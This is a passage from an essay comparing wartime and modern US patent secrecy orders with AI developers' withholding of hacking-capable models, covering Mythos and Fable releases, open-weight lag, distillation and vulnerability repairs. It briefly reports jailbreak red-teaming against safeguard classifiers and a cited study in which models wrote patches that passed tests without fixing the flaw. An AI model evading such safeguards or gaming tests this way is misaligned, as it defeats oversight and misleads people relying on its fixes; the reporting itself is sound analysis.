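How much a public record reveals also depends on what is being withheld. Announcing Mythos Preview probably told competitors little they would not have discovered anyway. Its existence would have been hard to hide once partner organisations were using it, and OpenAI soon had a model that did about as well in the same tests. If the record concerns a flaw in encryption, even naming the affected method could show an attacker where to look, so the public part may have to wait until users have replaced that method.

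## Renewal, appeal and the lifting of orders

Outsiders can usually examine a secrecy order only after it has ended, and most orders last a long time. About nine in ten of those in force in September 2024 were at least five years old. By contrast, Anthropic withheld its AI model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and nine weeks later put a model of the same class on general sale, with its hacking capabilities blocked.

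### Four agencies to lift one order

In the Second World War, any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted the order. According to Gross, when an agency wanted an order lifted, the application went back to the other three for review, which could take two to six months. Officials accepted two reasons for lifting an order: the enemy already had comparable technology, or the invention no longer had strategic value. Orders had no expiry date to force a decision, and inventors had no right of appeal.

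Gross quotes a 1945 account of the "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in effect. A reviewer could expect blame for releasing an invention that then helped the enemy, but risked little by keeping a harmless one secret, because hardly anyone knew about it.

The voting rules strengthened this tendency. As an illustration, suppose that each of four reviewers independently favours secrecy for an application with a probability of 0.1. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%. Suppose also that each reviewer later objects to release with a probability of 0.3, to play it safe. The chance that nobody objects is then 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%. Out of 100 applications, the office would make 34 secret and later lift about eight of those orders. That leaves 26 inventions secret, although each reviewer originally wanted secrecy for only ten.

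Modest changes to the rules would make a large difference. If secrecy required two votes, the office would impose it on only 5% of applications. If three votes out of four were enough to lift an order, it would lift 65% of the orders. But real reviewers read the same papers and often think alike, which weakens the effect of the rules. Four reviewers who always agreed would impose secrecy 10% of the time and lift it 70% of the time, as a single reviewer would.

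The surviving records suggest that the agencies seldom lifted orders one by one. Gross found 4,837 secrecy orders in the papers of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and only 311 of them are marked as lifted. Of the once-secret patents in Gross's data, 18% were granted before the mass release of November 1945, most of them after their orders ended earlier that year.

A Navy memorandum, Rose (1945), *Secrecy Order on Patent Applications*, shows how slowly the process of lifting orders could start. On 15 June 1945, more than five weeks after Germany's surrender, Lieutenant Commander R. H. Rose asked for permission to recommend withdrawing the orders on several applications from the National Cash Register Company. The applications covered electronic parts, such as a ring of tubes for counting and a device that produced a preset number of pulses, which could have been useful in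 calculating machines. Rose was still seeking agreement within the Navy, and the other agencies had yet to give their views.

The War Production Board was more systematic. In 1944 it reviewed all of the roughly 1,700 applications for which it had recommended secrecy, and by September 1945 the patent office had lifted nearly all of the resulting orders. The approaching end of the war must explain part of this, but the Board still found few inventions it wanted to keep secret once it had reviewed them all.

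### The General Rescinding Order

The mass release of 1945 was a compromise. At the August meeting Casper Ooms called, the War Department worried about inventions it thought should stay secret, so the General Rescinding Order gave the agencies 90 days to list exceptions.

Before this change, an order continued if any of the four agencies objected to lifting it or if nobody proposed to lift it. Under the new arrangement, an order ended unless an agency identified the invention as one it wanted to keep secret.

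Fewer than 800 orders survived, most of them covering nuclear energy, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development made sure that the atomic project's patents stayed sealed. According to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the patent office lifted 6,575 wartime orders. If that figure is right, the agencies requested that at most about one in nine of the orders then outstanding stay in force.

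The new default only partly explains why so many orders were lifted, since peace had removed the reason for many of them. But the War Department could have listed thousands of exceptions if it had thought them worth the trouble. The deadline forced the agencies to decide which orders to keep, and they kept few.

The General Rescinding Order applied only once, however, and the office kept its power to issue new orders. According to the wiki article, nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951, about three times as many as at the end of 1945.

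### The one-year term

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the deadline permanent by limiting each order to one year. The sponsoring agency can extend an order only by making what the U.S. Code calls "an affirmative determination" that secrecy is still necessary. The Act also ended the four-way veto, because only the agencies that caused an order have to agree to rescind it. With the illustrative numbers above, a single agency would agree to release 70% of the time.

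The Korean War emergency suspended the annual reviews until March 1979. Rene Tegtmeyer, an assistant commissioner of patents, told the House Committee on Government Operations that in July 1974 the patent office had asked the agencies to review orders more than 12 years old. When the emergency powers expired, the agencies had six months to decide on every order still in force. They renewed 3,300, an average of about 25 per working day.

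In 1979 agencies withdrew 15 secrecy orders after the patent office gave them information that pointed to a mistake, such as evidence that someone had already published the invention. The owners did not have to petition. These cases suggest that an outsider who cannot overrule an agency can still persuade it by supplying a relevant fact.

The annual review has led to few orders being lifted in recent years. The table uses figures from the Federation of American Scientists. The last column shows the orders lifted as a percentage of those in force at the start of the year.

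| Fiscal year | In force at start | New | Lifted | In force at end | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,878 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |

Over the five years, the patent office imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. The lifting rate stayed below 1% a year, and in fiscal 2021 the office lifted none of the almost 6,000 orders.

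The office used to lift a larger share of orders. In fiscal 2006 it lifted 81, or 1.6% of those in force, according to Federation of American Scientists figures. That is as many as it lifted from 2020 to 2024 combined. By fiscal 2017 the number had fallen to 28, or 0.5%, and the Federation (2017) remarked that agencies renewed most orders "year after year". For fiscal 2025, an unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, gives 102 new orders and 30 lifted. It cites no official source, but its numbers are consistent with the 2024 total and with Hansen's total of 6,543.

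Careful reviews could also produce a low rate. Designs for nuclear weapons stay dangerous for decades, and if agencies release the easy cases early, most of the remaining orders will be hard ones. But the recent figures show few early releases. The office imposed 318 orders from 2020 to 2023. Even if every order it lifted by September 2024 came from this group, three-quarters of the group would still have been in force.

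Another explanation is the procedure. The agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to renew it, and renewal takes almost no effort. So the Act's annual deadline resembles the one in the General Rescinding Order on paper, but lacks the pressure Ooms applied in 1945 when he called the agencies together to clear the backlog.

### How long orders last

The average of 4.1 years that de Rassenfosse and colleagues found covers only orders that had ended. This selection effect explains why the average is so short even though the lifting rate is below 1%.

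The average duration of lifted secrecy orders can greatly understate how long orders last overall, because it excludes those still in force. Suppose agencies lift ten of 100 orders after four years and renew the other 90 indefinitely. A researcher who sees only the ten would report an average of four years, which is correct for those orders but far too short for the whole group.

According to the federation's figures, at most 674 of the 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024 could have been issued since the start of fiscal 2020. The remaining orders, at least 5,797 or about 90%, had lasted five years or more.

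Most of the once-secret patents in the economists' matched sample date from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The end of the Cold War may have led agencies to release inventions unusually quickly, so a new order could last longer than 4.1 years even if it is eventually lifted.

### Petitions and appeals

An owner who wants an order lifted must first petition with evidence that secrecy is no longer necessary. If the sponsoring agency refuses, the owner can appeal to the secretary of commerce, whose department includes the patent office. Tegtmeyer defended this sequence in 1980, arguing that the people who know most about the case should decide first and can then advise the secretary.

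Few owners petition to have their secrecy orders rescinded. In November 2025 the USPTO estimated that it would receive five such petitions a year, fewer than one for every thousand orders. It expected each to take three hours, which would cost about $1,340 at the lawyers' rate it used. If that estimate is realistic, expense is not the main deterrent. Most owners are government agencies or their contractors and have little reason to object.

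There seems to be no public count of appeals to the secretary, or of how many have succeeded. The number of successful petitions is also unknown, but it must be small. Even if all five petitions filed each year succeeded, they would account for fewer than a third of the 81 orders lifted from 2020 to 2024. Agencies presumably lifted the rest on their own initiative or after informal requests.

Nestor considers success unlikely because applicants may not know why an agency chose their invention. An owner who doesn't know what the danger was cannot easily show that it has passed, though they can prove that a journal has already published the idea. Good advice may also be hard to find, since Hansen has practised patent law for more than 25 years without handling a secrecy order. Hansen also doubts that appeals within the same part of government offer much relief.

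Publicity helped to end the two cryptography orders of 1978 within months, but few owners have a story that interests reporters.

### GPT-2 in stages

AI developers experimented with delayed release well before the models of 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in large quantities.

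OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had published a replica of the full model, so further delay would have achieved little.

Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI see what people did with each version before publishing the next. But if nobody misuses a small model, that is only weak evidence that nobody will misuse a more capable one. Each release was also irreversible, like the publication of a patent, because anyone could download the weights and keep them.

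OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its policy publicly again after six months, and it did so in August. That gave outsiders a date for a review, which Anthropic did not offer when it withheld Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had not said in advance what evidence would lead it to release or withhold the full model.

### Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said it hoped eventually to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to all its users if it developed safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", according to its later announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 9 June, it said the safeguards were robust enough and launched both models.

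Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When one detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to the approved organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It planned a similar programme for selected biologists, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones.

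The public gained Fable 5's other abilities in June, such as software engineering and document analysis, but its hacking abilities remained withheld. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, as long as nobody tried to evade them.

The evidence on evasion was encouraging but incomplete. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such techniques completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough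 for its staff to detect them before anyone used them on a large scale. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

Whether that counts as reliably preventing misuse is a matter of judgement, because the April condition set no measurable standard. Outsiders could learn from it what kind of evidence mattered, but Anthropic alone decided when there was enough.

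Anthropic also knew its safeguards were too broad. Dianne Penn, a head of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the restrictions would affect some legitimate scientific and security work. At first Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. In August Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it still barred work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help someone make a weapon. So a company can correct an excessive restriction within weeks, without waiting for an annual review.

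### Withdrawn after three days

The US government disagreed with Anthropic about the release almost immediately. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers.

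According to Fortune (2026), officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic and the government therefore disagreed on the point the April condition had left vague. A published standard might not have prevented the dispute, but it would have given both sides something specific to argue about.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Four days later Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been lifted. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according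 to a second article in Fortune (2026). Outsiders could not have checked whether the model met that standard.

The less restricted model came back first, which makes sense if the government was worried about who could use it. Officials could check a short list of approved organisations much more quickly than they could satisfy themselves about the safeguards on a model open to the whole world. The episode may also be one of those behind VandeHei's claim that the administration had "pulled back" several models.

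The controls lasted 18 days, far less than the shortest term a patent owner can normally expect. Anthropic knew about the directive and had expert staff who could negotiate. It also had paying customers who noticed at once that the models were gone, whereas the owner of a secret invention often has no customers to complain.

The shutdown also showed that Anthropic could withdraw a model after releasing it. This makes an early release less risky than publishing a patent or GPT-2's weights, although withdrawing the model cannot undo harm that users have already done.

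### What had changed by June

Better safeguards were the only reason Anthropic had given in advance for the release, but since April its partners had also had nine weeks to use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic said that the models had helped defenders secure critically important programs, but it had not made the release depend on how many flaws they fixed. These repairs would matter most if the safeguards failed, because attackers would then have fewer flaws to exploit.

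Competitors had also made progress, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, a comparable model. Wartime officials openly accepted the enemy's possession of similar technology as grounds for lifting an order. Anthropic's condition did not mention competitors, but the company probably considered them, because their products reduced the benefit of withholding the model and increased the commercial cost of doing so.

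These changes call for different tests. Outsiders can attack the safeguards and publish the results, and partners can count the flaws they have repaired. A competitor's progress is easy to see once its product is on sale, but it doesn't show whether either product is safe. If a company doesn't say which change persuaded it to release the model, outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without the others.

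Anthropic has set no date for reconsidering the limits on Mythos, though it said in June that it planned to expand access steadily. It earns money from every customer it adds, so it has a reason to keep looking for ways to loosen the restrictions. That incentive is much weaker for a model that a company uses only in-house, and it hardly applies to a secret weakness in encryption. A review date would be most useful in those cases, because no customers are waiting for the secrecy to end.

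## Leaks and independent rediscovery

An invention can stop being secret because a spy steals it or someone else has the same idea, yet the secrecy order can stay in force. The inventor is then still barred from disclosing the invention, even though the foreign power that officials were worried about already has it.

### Words from secret patents

Gross tracked words to test whether the wartime secrecy orders had kept inventions out of print. The titles of patents filed between July 1940 and June 1945 contained 1,143 word stems (words without their endings) that had not appeared in any earlier patent title. Nearly 100 of these stems first appeared in patents that had been under a secrecy order.

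Gross measured how often each stem appeared in the full text of non-secret patents each year from 1935 to 1955. Gross excluded stems that were already common before they appeared in a title, and compared each remaining stem with its own earlier use. Before 1945, use of stems from secret patents grew no faster than use of other new stems. Use of the stems from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher until at least 1955.

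Gross repeated the test on Google Books, a large collection of scanned books that contained 1,089 of the stems, and found the same pattern. Stems from applications that officials had evaluated but not made secret showed no such jump in the books. Those inventions had also looked relevant to the war, so their vocabulary should have spread too if peace had simply made people write more about military technology.

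The test can't separate the effect of the secrecy orders from that of other wartime controls, such as the classification of government research, which also began to loosen in 1945. The mass release of patent applications took effect only on 30 November, so a rise in the figures for 1945 must have other causes as well, including the orders the patent office lifted earlier that year.

Words are also an imperfect sign of ideas. In a shorter account, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents. But Alexander Fleming named penicillin in 1929 and physicists published openly on nuclear fission in 1939, so scientists already used these words before they appeared in patent titles. The jump therefore shows that public discussion widened after the war, which is weaker evidence than a first disclosure would be.

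Above all, the test covers only what people published, and a foreign government that stole an invention would have had good reason not to disclose it.

### A spy at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos from 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, several weeks before the Americans first tested one. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb, which was closely based on the American design. The CIA had expected this to happen most likely in mid-1953. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

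Patent secrecy was strictest in nuclear energy, and Gross excluded the atomic bomb patents from the analysis because the mass release of 1945 did not apply to them. Secrecy kept the bomb's design from American engineers outside the project but not from the Soviet government. The US government did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, so for about four years it guarded the design without knowing that its main rival had it.

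The secrecy still had some value because it kept the design from other countries. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviet Union needed four years to produce the materials and build the bomb. A rival who steals a description has less research to do but must still pay for factories, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only computers to run the model.

### Discoveries made twice

Two cases from cryptography show how long a secret can last when someone else is working on the same problem. In one, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, classified its work. In the other, IBM kept a discovery secret at the NSA's request. Neither case involved a patent secrecy order.

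With a traditional cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography removes that need, because the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different one for decrypting them. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method that relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out how two people could agree on a secret key over an open line.

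Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method of key agreement in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised essentially the same factoring method as Cocks. GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until December 1997.

The IBM secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers in which the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the differences affect the results, which can reveal the key. IBM's designers knew the technique by 1974, when they were working on the Data Encryption Standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept its design criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the criteria would have revealed the technique. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990.

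| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption based on factoring | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Key agreement | GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

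These leads are measured to the date of publication, so they overstate how long the secret holders were the only ones with the idea. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a different public-key scheme in 1974 but could not get it published until 1978.

GCHQ gained little from its lead, because it made hardly any use of public-key cryptography before the idea became public. IBM used its secret to design a stronger cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. When Biham and Shamir attacked it, it held up much better than other ciphers of its time, and their best attack needed far too many chosen messages to be practical. FEAL, a cipher published in 1987 by Japanese researchers who did not know the secret, turned out to be very weak against the same technique.

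Four discoveries are too few to establish a typical lead, and they are not a random sample. Historians know of them because someone else made each discovery and the original holder later admitted having had it first. The table omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered or that an agency has never acknowledged.

### A simple model of survival

A formula can show how competition and leaks together limit the life of a secret. Suppose that *n* rivals are working towards the same discovery, that each reaches it at a constant rate *r* per year, and that leaks occur at a rate *q* per year. If all these events are independent, the probability that the secret survives for *t* years is

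exp(−(*nr* + *q*)*t*).

The rates add because any one event ends the secret. The secret's half-life, the time after which its chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is 0.693 divided by (*nr* + *q*).

If a specialised military invention has one rival, a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year and a leak rate of 0.02 a year, the combined rate is 0.07 and the half-life is about ten years. If an AI capability has five rivals, each with a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year, and a leak rate of 0.2 a year, the combined rate is 2.7 and the half-life is about three months. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

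Better security extends secrecy much more for the military invention than for the AI capability. If the holder of the military invention could prevent every leak, the half-life would increase from ten years to almost fourteen. For the AI capability, preventing every leak would add only about a week, because competitors would soon develop it independently.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Rivals learn, so the rate tends to rise over time, and news that something is possible can raise it further. Rivals read the same research and buy similar computers, so they may make the same discovery at about the same time. The model also counts a secret as lost once one rival has it, even if that rival also keeps it from the public.

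### How quickly other models caught up

OpenAI matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the UK's AISI published similar test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

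The announcement is a late starting point, since Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since February. OpenAI presumably also had GPT-5.5 for some time before outsiders tested it, so it could have trailed Anthropic by more or less than 23 days. A second company with the capability made Anthropic's restrictions less effective, but OpenAI also kept its model's weights private, so attackers still had to get past its safeguards.

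An open-weight model with the same abilities would remove even that obstacle. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

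AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar tools without the safeguards. It cautions that the figures do not predict how long open-weight developers will take to repeat the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The longer simulations are also weaker evidence than the short exercises, because there were fewer of them.

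Later tests gave similar or somewhat longer lags. In October, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, the group had found an average lag of only four months across all abilities. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly eight to ten months on private tests, but only four to six on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

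Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed. UK AISI and CAISI still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access.

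Epoch AI's estimate of the lag implies that GLM-5.3, which was available by mid-August, roughly matched the best closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early October and early November. In mid-October, Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

These measurements suggest that the 90-day Chinese lag cited by one of Reuters' sources in the encryption dispute is at the short end of the range for cybersecurity. However, they compare the release dates of public models, and a Chinese laboratory could have a better model in-house, as the American companies do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even Z.ai, which normally publishes its weights, held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model.

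### Stolen weights and copied answers

A rival can also catch up by stealing a model's weights. The clearest public cases so far are leaks by people who had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Restricted access is much safer if approved users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive a copy of the weights.

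That leaves the developer's own computers and staff as targets. The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack them, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in software. It concluded that protecting weights against the most capable governments would take years of further investment. The lack of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that a model's weights are safe, because a government that had stolen them could use the model privately, as the Soviet Union used Fuchs's information, and the developer might not notice for years.

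Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many requests, records the answers and trains another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models.

Distillation requires access to the model, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public also made it harder to copy. After a release, a developer can still block requests for the most dangerous skills, which leaves copiers fewer examples to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far behind in hacking. If so, Moonshot could copy the everyday abilities of American models more easily than the ones their safeguards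 suppress. But the gap could also result from differences in training data, computing power or priorities.

### When two teams find the same flaw

Matching a model's abilities is different from rediscovering a particular finding. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026, but not necessarily the same ones. If they were different, each discovery could have stayed secret for longer, but there would probably be more weaknesses left for others to find.

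Two teams with the same ability can find mostly different flaws. Suppose that a piece of software contains 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and that each team finds 50 at random. On average they will have only 2.5 in common, so 95% of what each team finds will be unknown to the other. In practice some flaws are easier to find than others, so the overlap would be larger.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, but outsiders can't use it to calculate how often other people find the same ones. The ledger marks some entries as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that match another of the company's own findings. Most of the increase from two duplicates in September to more than 1,600 in November therefore reflects poor bookkeeping, not rediscovery. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, reports this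 increase in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) but takes it as a sign that other people had found the flaws first.

Individual cases provide better evidence. VulnCheck identified several flaws listed in the ledger that developers had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them. One was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Another security team, AISLE, had discovered it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

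One feature of the ledger could help measure rediscovery in future. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from a full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but any later change to the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic publishes the description, readers can check that it had already been written when the hash appeared. The commitment date in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was published, so only the hash's publication date counts as proof.

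If OpenAI and Anthropic had both published hashes of their encryption findings, outsiders could later establish what each company knew and when. Outsiders could not tell from the hashes alone whether the findings matched, because two descriptions of the same weakness would produce different hashes. A reviewer who had both descriptions could compare them immediately.

### Repairs under Project Glasswing

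While its partners used Mythos Preview to check their own products, Anthropic searched open-source software for flaws. Anyone can inspect such software, and volunteers often maintain it. The table shows the progress of this search. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

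| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at the end of April, maintainers had hardly begun repairing the reported flaws. Nearly seven months after the announcement, they had repaired about one in eight. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers repaired about three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new flaws were reported.

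This calculation probably overstates the problem, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that don't need repair. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of Anthropic's findings, only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic says 94.2% of those are real, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers may decide not to repair.

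VulnCheck and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both give a much lower number of repairs, 217. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, maintainers had released repairs for 629 flaws, but only 217 of these were marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, although Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them.

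Neither figure includes what the partner organisations repaired in their own products. Anthropic said that by late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla alone found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies with paid engineers can evidently work much faster than volunteers, but no public total of the partners' repairs exists, so outsiders can't judge how well most of them used the time.

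The main constraint is the time people have to check and fix flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to write patches. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had managed to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It now sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which gets the information out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

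The volume of reports can also weaken secrecy. Maintainers normally receive reports of flaws privately so they can fix them before attackers learn of them. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many.

AI can't yet take over much of the repair work unsupervised. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often closed one route of attack and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The models may do better on simpler flaws, but someone still has to check their repairs.

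A software fix can reveal the flaw it corrects, because open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the change. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The model is weaker than Mythos Preview, and anyone can download it. Restricting access to the best models does not shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, but developers can shorten it by releasing updates sooner.

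## What secrecy costs inventors and later innovation

The wartime secrecy orders largely kept inventions out of print, and so away from American engineers who could have built on them. Two economic studies measure part of this loss, one using patents from the Second World War and the other using patents from 1982 to 2000. In both, people without government research contracts seem to have lost the most.

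### Firms that left their fields

Gross searched the records of three wartime agencies and found 8,475 applications that the patent office had ordered secret, about three-quarters of all the applications it ordered secret. For applications from 1940 and 1941, secrecy doubled the wait for a patent, adding roughly two and a half years. Some owners also risked losing patents abroad. The National Cash Register Company stood to lose British patent rights unless it pursued an application, which the American order forbade.

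To find out whether secrecy changed what firms worked on, Gross calculated what share of each owner's wartime applications in a field became secret, and tested whether owners with a high share were less likely to patent in that field after the war. The test covers 727 owner-field pairs in which the owner had patented in the field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order there during the war. Comparing each firm's patenting before and after its first order would have been misleading. Firms tend to file applications in bursts, and only a firm that is filing can receive an order, so the order would seem to have caused the burst around it.

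The table shows the estimated effect on an owner whose wartime applications in a field all became secret, compared with an owner almost none of whose applications did. The figures are percentage-point changes since the early 1930s in the chance of filing at least one patent in the field.

| Owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
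| With government research contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Larger | −22 | −18 | −18 |

The estimates for contractors and for larger owners are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Contractors had the government as a customer for their secret inventions, which may have given them a reason to stay in the field.

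Gross also checked whether the heavily affected owners were already leaving these fields before the war. The group as a whole was not, but the estimate for small owners in 1935–39 is already −27 points. That estimate is imprecise. If it is right, it accounts for part of the later 67-point drop.

The same problem is worse in a second comparison, which measures whether owners patented in any field. Owners that had specialised in one field before the war show the largest declines after it, of 61 to 85 points. But these owners already showed a drop of 52 points by the late 1930s, before any secrecy orders existed, so the orders can explain only a fraction of their decline.

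A firm that stops patenting may have stopped inventing, or it may have switched to trade secrets. Gross thinks research probably fell, because he would expect large firms to react more strongly if only legal strategy had changed. That argument is indirect, and patent data cannot settle the question.

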